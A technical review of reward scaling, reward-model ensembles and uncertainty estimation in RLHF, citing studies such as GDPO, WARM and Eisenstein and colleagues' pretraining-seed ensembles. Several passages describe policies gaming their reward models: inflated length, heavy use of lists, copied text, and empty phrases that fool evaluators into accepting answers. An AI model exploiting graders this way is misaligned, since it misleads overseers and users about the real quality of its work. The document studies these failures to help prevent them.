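How to scale rewards has become a practical question in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When there are several rewards, developers commonly add them first and then scale the total.

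Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before scaling them within a group discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns nothing, the second gets a scaled reward of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two. Scaling each reward separately and then adding gives the second answer 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two. The method then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

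In another example, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The second reward is one minus the first, so the separately scaled rewards cancel when added with equal weights. The paper therefore overstates the advantage of separate scaling when it claims that the method preserves a difference that the totals hide.

In experiments, separate scaling raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 2.3% for one with 4 billion, while keeping more answers within a length limit. Simply omitting the division by the standard deviation did not help in a test on tool use. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, was also trained without this division, but to reduce a bias related to question difficulty.

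Weights may still fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because training tends to raise the easy one first. Liu and colleagues found it more effective to count the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. For example, an answer might earn credit for brevity only if it is correct.

Later projects have adopted separate scaling. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it with weights to train a search agent. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, uses it when a vision-language model scores an image on several test points. Such scores resemble rubric marks, which separate scaling can distort. If only one of 16 answers passes a criterion, its scaled mark is 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each passing answer when half pass. If that single pass is a judge's mistake, training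 gives it almost four times the weight it would have if half the answers had passed.

### A test with nine image reward models

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly tested changing the weights of reward models and dropping a weak one in *Follow-Your-Preference++*. They trained two image generation models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to fill in missing parts of pictures. For each prompt, nine reward models ranked 16 candidate images, and the images with the best and worst average ranks became a training pair. Some of the reward models measure how well an image matches its description and others measure how attractive it looks, so their disagreements reflect both errors and real differences in what they measure.

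Averaging each image's ranks across the reward models avoids the problem of scale. This is a Borda count with the reward models as voters, and it also ignores how much higher a model scores one image than another. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, out of 100, on one benchmark.

| Reward used for training | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
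| Average rank of all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

HPSv2 favors brighter, busier and more colorful images than PickScore does. This suits FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plain, but not BrushNet, whose pictures are already vivid. The ensemble performed nearly as well as the better reward model in each case, so a developer would not have needed to know which to choose.

After tuning the training settings, Yuan and colleagues tried other versions of the ensemble.

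| Ensemble | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore, the weakest member | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Weights proportional to earlier GPT-4 ratings | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Weights that favor the best members more strongly | 83.1 | 88.1 |

Dropping the weak member seems to help, but the evidence is limited. GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the final ratings, which favors the weighted versions. The earlier ratings for FLUX.1 Fill ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7, so the proportional weights differed by about 1% and should have changed few training pairs. The 1.6-point gain is therefore probably due in large part to chance variation between training runs, which could also explain the 1.4-point gain from dropping VQAScore.

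The ensemble's images fell between those of HPSv2 and PickScore in brightness, complexity and color, which is consistent with opposite biases partly canceling. Biases that the reward models shared did not cancel. As training on HPSv2's choices continued, other reward models rated the images higher while GPT-4's ratings fell. A later version of the ensemble, which also used the size of the difference in average rank, amplified the shared biases. To offset them, Yuan and colleagues gave more weight to two models that measure how well an image matches its description.

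## Building reward models that err differently

No rule for combining scores can remove an error that every member shares, so a developer who wants a better ensemble needs members that share fewer errors. Members can differ in their final layer, their fine-tuning, their base model or the comparisons they learn from. Each difference turns some shared errors into individual ones, which averaging reduces. The table lists the options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

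| What differs between members | Errors that can become individual | Errors that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Accidents in fitting the last layer | Those from the network's features, the base model and the comparisons |
| Low-rank adapters | Accidents in how fine-tuning changes the features | Those from the base model and the comparisons |
| Fine-tuning seed | The same accidents, now in all the weights | Those from the base model and the comparisons |
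| Sample of comparisons | Slips in particular labels | Those from the base model and from biases common to the labelers |
| Pretraining seed | Accidents of pretraining | Those from the architecture, the pretraining text and the comparisons |
| Model family | Habits of one base model | Those from the comparisons and from text that the families have in common |

None of the options in the table removes a bias shared by all the labels. To address it, a developer needs different labelers or a check from outside the ensemble.

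### Several heads on one network

The final layer of a reward model, often called its head, multiplies each of the network's features by a weight and adds up the results. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The network runs once per answer however many heads it has, so scoring takes little more compute than with a single reward model.

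Experiments on the design used the open OPT family, with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and policies and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell over a long PPO run. The three-headed model avoided most of this decline and reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. It also needed only one training pass through the comparisons, while each separate model had three.

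This result could mean that separate heads provide enough variety, or that three separate models trained from one base vary little to begin with. There is a mathematical reason to suspect the second explanation. If the rest of the network is frozen, the Bradley-Terry likelihood normally has a single peak as a function of the head's weights, so all the heads approach the same weights wherever they start, and differ only because training stops early. Ahmed and colleagues trained the rest of the network too, but every head still receives the same features. If the network represents "14 miles" and "70 miles" in the same way, no head can score the correct distance higher.

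Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads because, they say, earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth ensemble member. Coste and colleagues had in fact found that a fourth member helped noticeably. Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that many heads would add more noise than useful variety.

A later design trains the heads in an extra phase with a squared-error loss. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes it as using the variance across heads to measure confidence and the lowest head's score to moderate the reward during PPO. Because the heads share one network, they still share the errors that come from it.

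### Separate low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives ensemble members different features while training few parameters. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA to it. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B the reverse. Together, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. An ensemble can store one copy of W and a separate A and B for each member, but every member still has to process each answer separately.

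Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that five adapters trained in the ordinary way came out too alike for their spread to be of much use. They therefore added a term to the fitting objective that favors variety. For one adapted weight matrix, with the members' A matrices stacked on top of one another to form **A**, training aims to

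maximize: log-likelihood of the average score + λ · ‖**A**‖\* / ‖**A**‖F

The nuclear norm ‖**A**‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to inputs in different directions. The Frobenius norm ‖**A**‖F is the square root of the sum of their squares, and dividing by it stops training from raising the term just by making the weights larger. Suppose each of the five adapters responds equally to 8 directions. The ratio is √8, or about 2.8, if they all use the same 8, and rises to √40, or about 6.3, if they use 40 different directions.

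A fully fine-tuned Llama 2 reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the answer people preferred 68.5% of the time on comparisons of helpful answers. An ensemble of five ordinary adapters reached 71.0%, and an ensemble of five adapters trained with the extra term reached 72.0%. The adapters had only 1.25% as many trainable weights as the full model. On comparisons of summaries, using a much smaller model, both adapter ensembles scored 69.7% and full fine-tuning scored 69.4%.

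More varied adapters did not prevent overoptimization on their own. When Zhai and colleagues trained a summarization policy on the varied ensemble's average score, the gold score still fell. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from that average prevented the fall. They mainly compared their method with a policy trained on one fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra term.

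The term also measures variety in the adapters' weights, which need not produce variety in their errors. Many features of a network carry some information about an answer's length, so five adapters could respond to five different features and all reward length.

Another weakness is that the likelihood depends only on the average score. Adding any amount to one member's score and subtracting the same amount from another's leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged. The data therefore don't determine how far apart the members' scores should be, so the spread partly reflects the developer's choice of λ.

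Adapters nevertheless seem to be a better source of variety than heads. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. This would be expected if the heads are limited mainly by the features they share.

### Fine-tuning seeds and samples of the comparisons

Most reward model ensembles consist of complete models fine-tuned from the same base model with different random seeds. An ensemble of five takes five times as much storage and compute as a single model. The experiment by Coste and colleagues showed that such models can each make harmful errors that the others don't share, and that an ensemble reduces these errors.

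Theory also supports averaging over training runs, within limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds how much true reward a policy can lose when it is trained on an approximate reward, based on how far the two rewards differ on the base model's answers. The paper then derives how quickly an average of reward models drawn from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, converges. But the average converges to the mean of that distribution, which equals the true reward only if the runs have no shared error.

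Training each member on its own sample of the comparisons also reduces the errors that members share because they learned from the same data. In the usual method, called the bootstrap, the developer draws with replacement as many comparisons as the dataset contains. Each sample then includes about 63% of the distinct comparisons, so a mislabelled one has no influence on about 37% of the members. The drawback is that each member learns from fewer distinct comparisons.

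### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on what makes reward models err differently. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

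Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of helpful answers in a dialogue. In the third, the reward model predicted whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpful answers and 91.3% on consistency, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

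The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. The table shows the average score given to the best of 64 summaries by the model that chose it, by other models from the same pretraining run, and by models from other runs.

| Reward model size | Model that chose | Same pretraining run | Other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
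| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, the model that chose a summary scored it 0.53 points higher than models from other runs did, but only 0.25 points higher than models from its own run did. Checking it against models from the same run would therefore show less than half of the overstatement found by comparing it with other runs, and less than a third at the two smaller sizes. Even 0.53 points may underestimate the overstatement, since all 25 models learned from the same comparisons.

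Two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, and two from different runs did so in 26%. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed thus varied the choices more in larger models, though still less than changing the pretraining seed did.

Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and chose answers by each ensemble's mean score. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen answer beat the starting policy's answer. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons judged which answer was better.

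| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpful answers, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpful answers, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpful answers, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

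On summaries at the largest size, an ensemble of reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate 2.0 points above a single model's, and an ensemble with different pretraining seeds raised it 4.7 points. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The pretraining ensemble's win rate was 90.0% with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum, which was the worst of the four rules tested.

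A larger reward model can be an alternative to a varied ensemble. On summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model won about as often as an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds, even though the ensemble has more parameters in total. On helpful answers, the ensemble did slightly better.

PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons, also judged the results for the largest reward models. It rated both kinds of ensemble above single models in best-of-n. The advantage of pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds was statistically significant for summaries but not for helpful answers.

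In reinforcement learning, variety among the reward models mattered most when they were small and the KL penalty was weak. The next table shows the larger T5 model's scores for policies trained to give helpful answers using 220-million-parameter reward models combined by the mean rule.

| KL weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
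| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty eventually lowered quality with every kind of reward, but the decline came later and was much smaller when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, using either ensemble's mean score caused no decline within the range tested. However, judging with PaLM 2 revealed more overoptimization than judging with the larger T5 model. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it probably missed some of the errors those comparisons caused.

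Ensembles helped little on the consistency task, and those that varied the pretraining seed did hardly better than those that varied the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' answers had moved far from the preference data. They examined policies trained on the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds and found five such changes:

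- The share of helpful answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied word for word from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for consistency became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, and a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer to get wrong.

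Policies each trained on a single member changed in the same directions. The share of lists reached about 50% in only three of these five policies, but it also did so in the policy trained on the ensemble. An exploit can therefore survive averaging even if some members reward it less than others.

These changes seem to have different causes. The labelers preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training amplified those preferences. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favored them. The models may have learned to reward a related feature, such as tidy organization, and generalized it in the same way to answers unlike the training data. Reward models that differ only in pretraining seed still share the same comparisons, architecture and source of pretraining text, so varying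 the seed offers little protection against either cause.

The researchers identified these exploits from statistics and did not ask readers whether each change made the answers worse. A list can be the best format for some questions. Still, a jump from 8% to 50% is hard to explain by what labelers wanted, and a summary that doubles in length has lost part of its purpose.

### Why the gold-model experiments looked better

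Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it, even though their pretraining ensembles were more varied. The findings probably differ mainly because Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to provide the labels and judge the results. Human comparisons contain biases, and a judge trained on other data can detect some of the damage those biases cause.

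The training procedure differed too. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and the KL divergence at successive points of a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight, roughly until it stopped improving. They argue that a policy taken midway through a run may not have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence. By the same reasoning, it may also have found fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

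The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles improved the answers chosen in best-of-n, although Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 answers and Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500. Coste and colleagues also saw some overoptimization in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For a developer who works with human labels, the less favorable study, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is the better guide because its reward models could learn the labelers' biases.

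### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed a way to get much of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, average their weights into a single network, and use that network to score answers. The fine-tuning runs differ in the order of the comparisons, the learning rate and the dropout rate. They can also start from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reward modeling.

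It is not obvious that averaging weights should produce a working network. Let φ̄ be the average weights and φ̄ + δⱼ the weights of member j. When the δⱼ are small, a Taylor expansion gives

average of the members' scores ≈ score at φ̄ + ½ · average of δⱼᵀHδⱼ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The terms proportional to δⱼ vanish because the δⱼ add up to zero. Averaging the weights is therefore almost the same as averaging the scores, as long as fine-tuning has left the members close together.

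Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch usually doesn't work, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging would mix unrelated units. Starting from the same pretrained model keeps the units aligned. Ramé and colleagues checked this by averaging the weights of pairs of reward models in various proportions. The combined model's accuracy was at least the average of the two original models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions.

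The two kinds of averaging differ more when labels are noisy. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared the two methods on pairs of models. Averaging the weights reproduced the swapped labels much less often than averaging the scores did. Weight averaging was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training data but more accurate on summaries from new policies.

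They explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which a feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. If a fraction p of training runs learn the feature, averaging the models' scores gives it strength p. Averaging their weights instead gives it strength p in each layer, and multiplying the layers gives p². A quirk that 20% of runs learn therefore has strength 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that 90% learn has strength 0.81 instead of 0.9. Different runs memorize different labeling mistakes, so averaging the weights suppresses these mistakes more than averaging the scores does.

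The same calculation shows why the method can't remove a shared error. A length bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. The weight of a useful feature that 70% of runs learn falls from 0.7 to 0.49, so the bias becomes more important relative to that feature. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too.

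Protection against random label noise is still useful. In experiments modeled on those of Coste and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that overoptimization was more pronounced with 25% label noise and with fewer comparisons. Coste and colleagues found that the mean of five scores did better than single models when a quarter of the labels were wrong, so Ramé and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that averaging scores fails to improve robustness to noisy labels.

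In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on a reward model made by averaging the weights of six reward models beat a policy trained on the best single one 79.4% of the time. PaLM-L, the language model that had labelled the comparisons, was also the judge, so this test has the same weakness as other gold-model experiments. It also provides little evidence about ensembles of scores, which Ramé and colleagues limited to two members because of the computing resources they require. When both methods used two reward models, averaging weights did better than averaging scores in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as measured by a larger reward model.

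Unlike an ordinary ensemble, the method produces a single network that gives a single score, so there is no spread to penalize or to use in choosing answers for labeling. The members must also start from the same pretrained model, so the developer can't mix pretraining seeds or model families. Ramé and colleagues suggest instead combining reward models fitted to data from different groups of labelers. They did not test this, but it could reduce biases that differ between the groups.

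### Members from different model families

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a model five times, but they can download five open models, so a mixed-family ensemble may cost less than one with several pretraining seeds. Developers then need to put the models' scores on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab standardize each model's scores using data kept separate from training and testing. If a one-point difference doesn't reflect the same difference in quality everywhere on a model's scale, they recommend using held-out answers to fit a conversion from scores to a common measure of quality. Replacing scores with ranks is not enough to justify adding them.

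Mixing reward models from different families can help if their biases point in different directions. Christian and colleagues, for example, found opposite biases in Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Measurements suggest the benefit is modest. In Kohli's study of prompted judges, errors were only slightly less correlated across families than within them. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, an ensemble drawn from five reward models in three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, although that estimate may be too low.

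A policy can also find answers that evaluators from several families overrate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a panel of evaluators from four families did not prevent overoptimization on school mathematics. After long training with itself as the only evaluator, the policy filled its solutions with empty phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repeated the final answer. With the panel, the policy produced similar phrases, and most of the evaluators accepted them. The researchers suspect that such phrases exploit a tendency in evaluators to answer "Yes" whatever the question.

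A few correct answers helped more than the extra families did. When the evaluator's instructions included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable during long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This test used the policy as its own evaluator, and school mathematics has answers that are easy to check, so the same small share might not be enough for open-ended writing. The evaluators were also prompted language models, so a more direct test for reward models would fit several families to the same comparisons and measure their ensemble against one of the same size from a single family.

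### Variety against accuracy

Making reward models more varied can make them less accurate. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, which avoids training more models. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate and later ones too similar, so the results were worse than with separate runs. Increasing the number of separately trained reward models from six to ten delayed overoptimization but did not raise the best quality reached. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the four additional models were less accurate.

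For averages of scores, one can work out how inaccurate a new member may be before it does harm. Let V be the error variance of the average of J members, s² the new member's error variance, and c the covariance between its error and the existing average error. With equal weights, the new average has error variance

(J²V + 2Jc + s²) / (J + 1)²

This is lower than V when s² + 2Jc < (2J + 1)V.

An ensemble of five members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6 has V = 0.68. The table shows the effect of adding a sixth member, depending on how strongly its error correlates with that of each existing member.

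| Correlation with existing members | Error variance of the average if s² = 1 | Largest s² that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.62 |

Adding a sixth member of the same kind barely improves the average, and makes it worse if the new member's error variance is more than 12% higher than the others'. A member whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.3 can have more than two and a half times their error variance and still improve the average. Correlations between judges from different companies suggest that 0.5 is more realistic than 0.3, and at 0.5 the new member helps only if its error variance is less than 45% higher than the others'.

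A developer therefore can't judge a candidate by its accuracy alone or by how often it disagrees with the others, since a model that scores answers at random will also disagree with them often. Held-out accuracy is an especially poor guide when candidates are as close as the 25 models of Eisenstein and colleagues. The developer has to estimate the covariance c from answers of known quality, preferably ones written by a policy that has already been trained against the ensemble.

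## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

The spread of an ensemble's scores is one way to estimate how far off a reward model's score may be. Other estimates need only a single network, so they take much less compute while a policy trains. Developers use these estimates to steer a policy away from answers whose scores are uncertain, to decide which answers to label, and to send hard cases to a better judge.

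In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty, mentioned earlier, is variation in the labels themselves and doesn't shrink. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, gives a formula that separates them. Let Y be 1 if answer A wins a comparison and 0 if it loses, and let pⱼ be the probability that model j gives to a win. Then

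variance of Y = variance of pⱼ across models + average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the variance of the models' predictions, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance a model gives that response A is preferred. If two models both give A a 50% chance, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the parts are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but more comparisons would help only where the models disagree. The epistemic part measures disagreement only among the models the developer considers, so a mistake they all share doesn't increase it.

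### Five estimators

The most common estimate is the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores. It grows for answers far from the training data only if the members extrapolate differently. *RewardUQ* tests a version that needs little compute, with 20 small heads on one frozen language model. A penalty in the fitting objective pulls each head toward its own random starting weights, so the heads remain different where the training comparisons don't constrain them.

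Dropout at test time gets many scores from one network. The developer switches off a random fraction p of the final features, computes the score, and repeats this with other random choices. The standard deviation of the results serves as the uncertainty. For a linear head with weights θᵢ and features zᵢ, if the remaining features are scaled up to keep the average score unchanged, the variance is

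(p / (1 − p)) · Σᵢ θᵢ²zᵢ²

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. If the comparisons contain no information about a feature, its weight may end up near zero, and the feature adds almost nothing to the estimated uncertainty even though its effect on quality is unknown. *RewardUQ* instead applies dropout to a policy, and the reward is the log ratio of that policy's probabilities to the starting policy's, so the formula doesn't apply exactly.

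A Bayesian linear head deals better with such a feature. The developer freezes the network and treats the head's weights as unknown, with a normal distribution around zero. Each comparison then narrows that distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the comparisons enter through the matrix

H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how narrow the distribution is at the start. The uncertainty of an answer with features z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

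Suppose that λ = 1, the only features are tone and length, and the data consist of 99 comparisons in which the two answers differ by one unit of tone and have the same length. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 for tone and 1 for length, so the uncertainty is 0.1 for one unit of tone, 1 for one unit of length, and 10 for ten units of length. The estimated uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, as long as the network maps unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar features.

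This H depends on which answers the labelers compared but not on which they preferred, because swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves it unchanged. A thousand biased labels therefore reduce the uncertainty exactly as much as a thousand accurate ones. (The full formula also gives more weight to comparisons that the model finds close, which lets the labels have an indirect effect. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation.)

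The method also assumes that the score is a linear function of the features. In the earlier example, reward models add about 1 point per 100 words even though quality stops rising at 300 words. If the comparisons determine that slope to within 0.05 points per 100 words, the estimated uncertainty for a 1,000-word answer is 0.5 points, but its score is 7 points too high.

Other reward models output a variance along with the score. *RewardUQ* describes one by Lou and colleagues, which treats the reward of each answer as normally distributed with mean r and variance s². The probability that one answer beats another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions. A two-point lead gives an 88% chance of winning when both variances are zero, but about 73% when s = 2 for both answers. This variance is aleatoric, like the one in distributional preference learning. For answers unlike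 the training data, the network has to extrapolate the variance as well as the score, so the variance may be far too small.

The last method predicts quantiles. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on numerical ratings to output, for each level τ, a value that a fraction τ of ratings should fall below. The loss is τu for a rating that is u above the predicted value and (1 − τ)u for one that is u below it. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the total loss is smallest when 90% of ratings are below the prediction. The model's score is the predicted median.

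The fitted quantiles may be wrong, so Pan and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to set the width of the intervals. The quantiles divide the scale into bands, and an interval is the shortest run of m neighboring bands. For each held-out answer, they find the smallest m whose interval contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, they take the 900th smallest of these values and use it as m for all new answers. If a new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its smallest m is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 answers, so its interval contains its rating with at least 90% probability.

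This guarantee holds on average over all answers from that source. Pan and colleagues prove that the coverage eventually holds for individual answers too, but their proof assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones. Neither result applies once training moves the policy to different answers. The guarantee also applies to ratings, not true quality, so if all raters overrate confident answers, the intervals will contain the inflated ratings.

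| Estimator | Kind of uncertainty | Answers far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across members | Epistemic, individual errors only | Grows if the members extrapolate differently |
| Dropout | Intended as epistemic | Grows with features that the head already uses |
| Bayesian linear head | Epistemic, for the head's weights only | Grows if the network gives the answer unusual features |
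| Predicted mean and variance | Aleatoric | Need not grow |
| Quantile and conformal intervals | Mainly aleatoric | Need not grow, and the guarantee no longer holds |

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half the predictions average 90% but come true 80% of the time, and the other half have no gap, the error is 0.05.

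A reward model can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated if the test includes each pair in both orders, but it can't rank answers. Calibration also doesn't expose biased labels. If labelers choose the more confident answer 80% of the time whether or not it is right, a model that predicts 80% for the more confident answer is perfectly calibrated against their choices.

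How developers record labels also matters. Hahami and colleagues point out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference look the same once each is recorded as a single winner. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and fitting with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The harm comes from rounding the labels rather than from the choice of loss, because the ordinary log-likelihood would also fit graded labels correctly.

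Good overall calibration can hide bad choices among responses to the same prompt, as can a high correlation pooled over prompts. Zhang and colleagues cite research on language models' confidence in their own reasoning, in which methods that were well calibrated overall often failed to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

### Four methods under the same conditions

*RewardUQ* compared the 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the compute required, they tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about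 62,000 comparisons, trained it on two further datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000, and tested it on RewardBench.

Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − ku to r + ku. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. With w for the overall accuracy, C for the share of comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and F for the share on which it is confident and wrong, the study ranks methods by

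C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The Bayesian head did best in most settings but worse than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the small heads depend on frozen features, and both gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model. When training started from a plain Qwen3 model, adapters and dropout did better because they also train the features. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors were similar across methods and mostly below 0.1.

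The ranking partly measures accuracy instead of the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Take a reward model that is right on 80% of comparisons. If its intervals have zero width, all its predictions count as confident and it scores 0.40. If its intervals are wider, so that it makes confident, correct predictions on 40% of comparisons and confident, wrong ones on 4%, it scores only 0.37, although 91% of its confident predictions are correct. The researchers limit this problem by excluding badly calibrated settings during tuning, and they acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs. They also set k to 2 for the small heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head, which affects which predictions count as confident.

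Separate intervals can also overstate the uncertainty about how two similar answers compare. In the example with tone and length, consider two answers that are both 5 units long and differ by half a unit of tone. Each score has an uncertainty of about 5, but the difference between the scores has an uncertainty of only 0.05, and that difference determines which answer best-of-n picks.

The researchers did not train any policies because they wanted to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the effects of reinforcement learning. The study therefore doesn't show which method best prevents overoptimization.

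### Does the spread show where the model is wrong?

Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters in most experiments, and gave each member a new random final layer. They trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons between summaries.

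The researchers had human choices between summaries but not the exact probability that people prefer one summary to another, so they trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on a subset of the data, and measured each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the error was at most 0.36. The correlation rose modestly with more members and larger models. Training the members on different halves of the data instead of the same data made no significant difference.

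The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated against human labels, so good calibration doesn't show that the spread identifies the mistakes. The correlation between the spread and real errors may be even lower than 0.36, because the model used as ground truth had learned any biases in the human labels.

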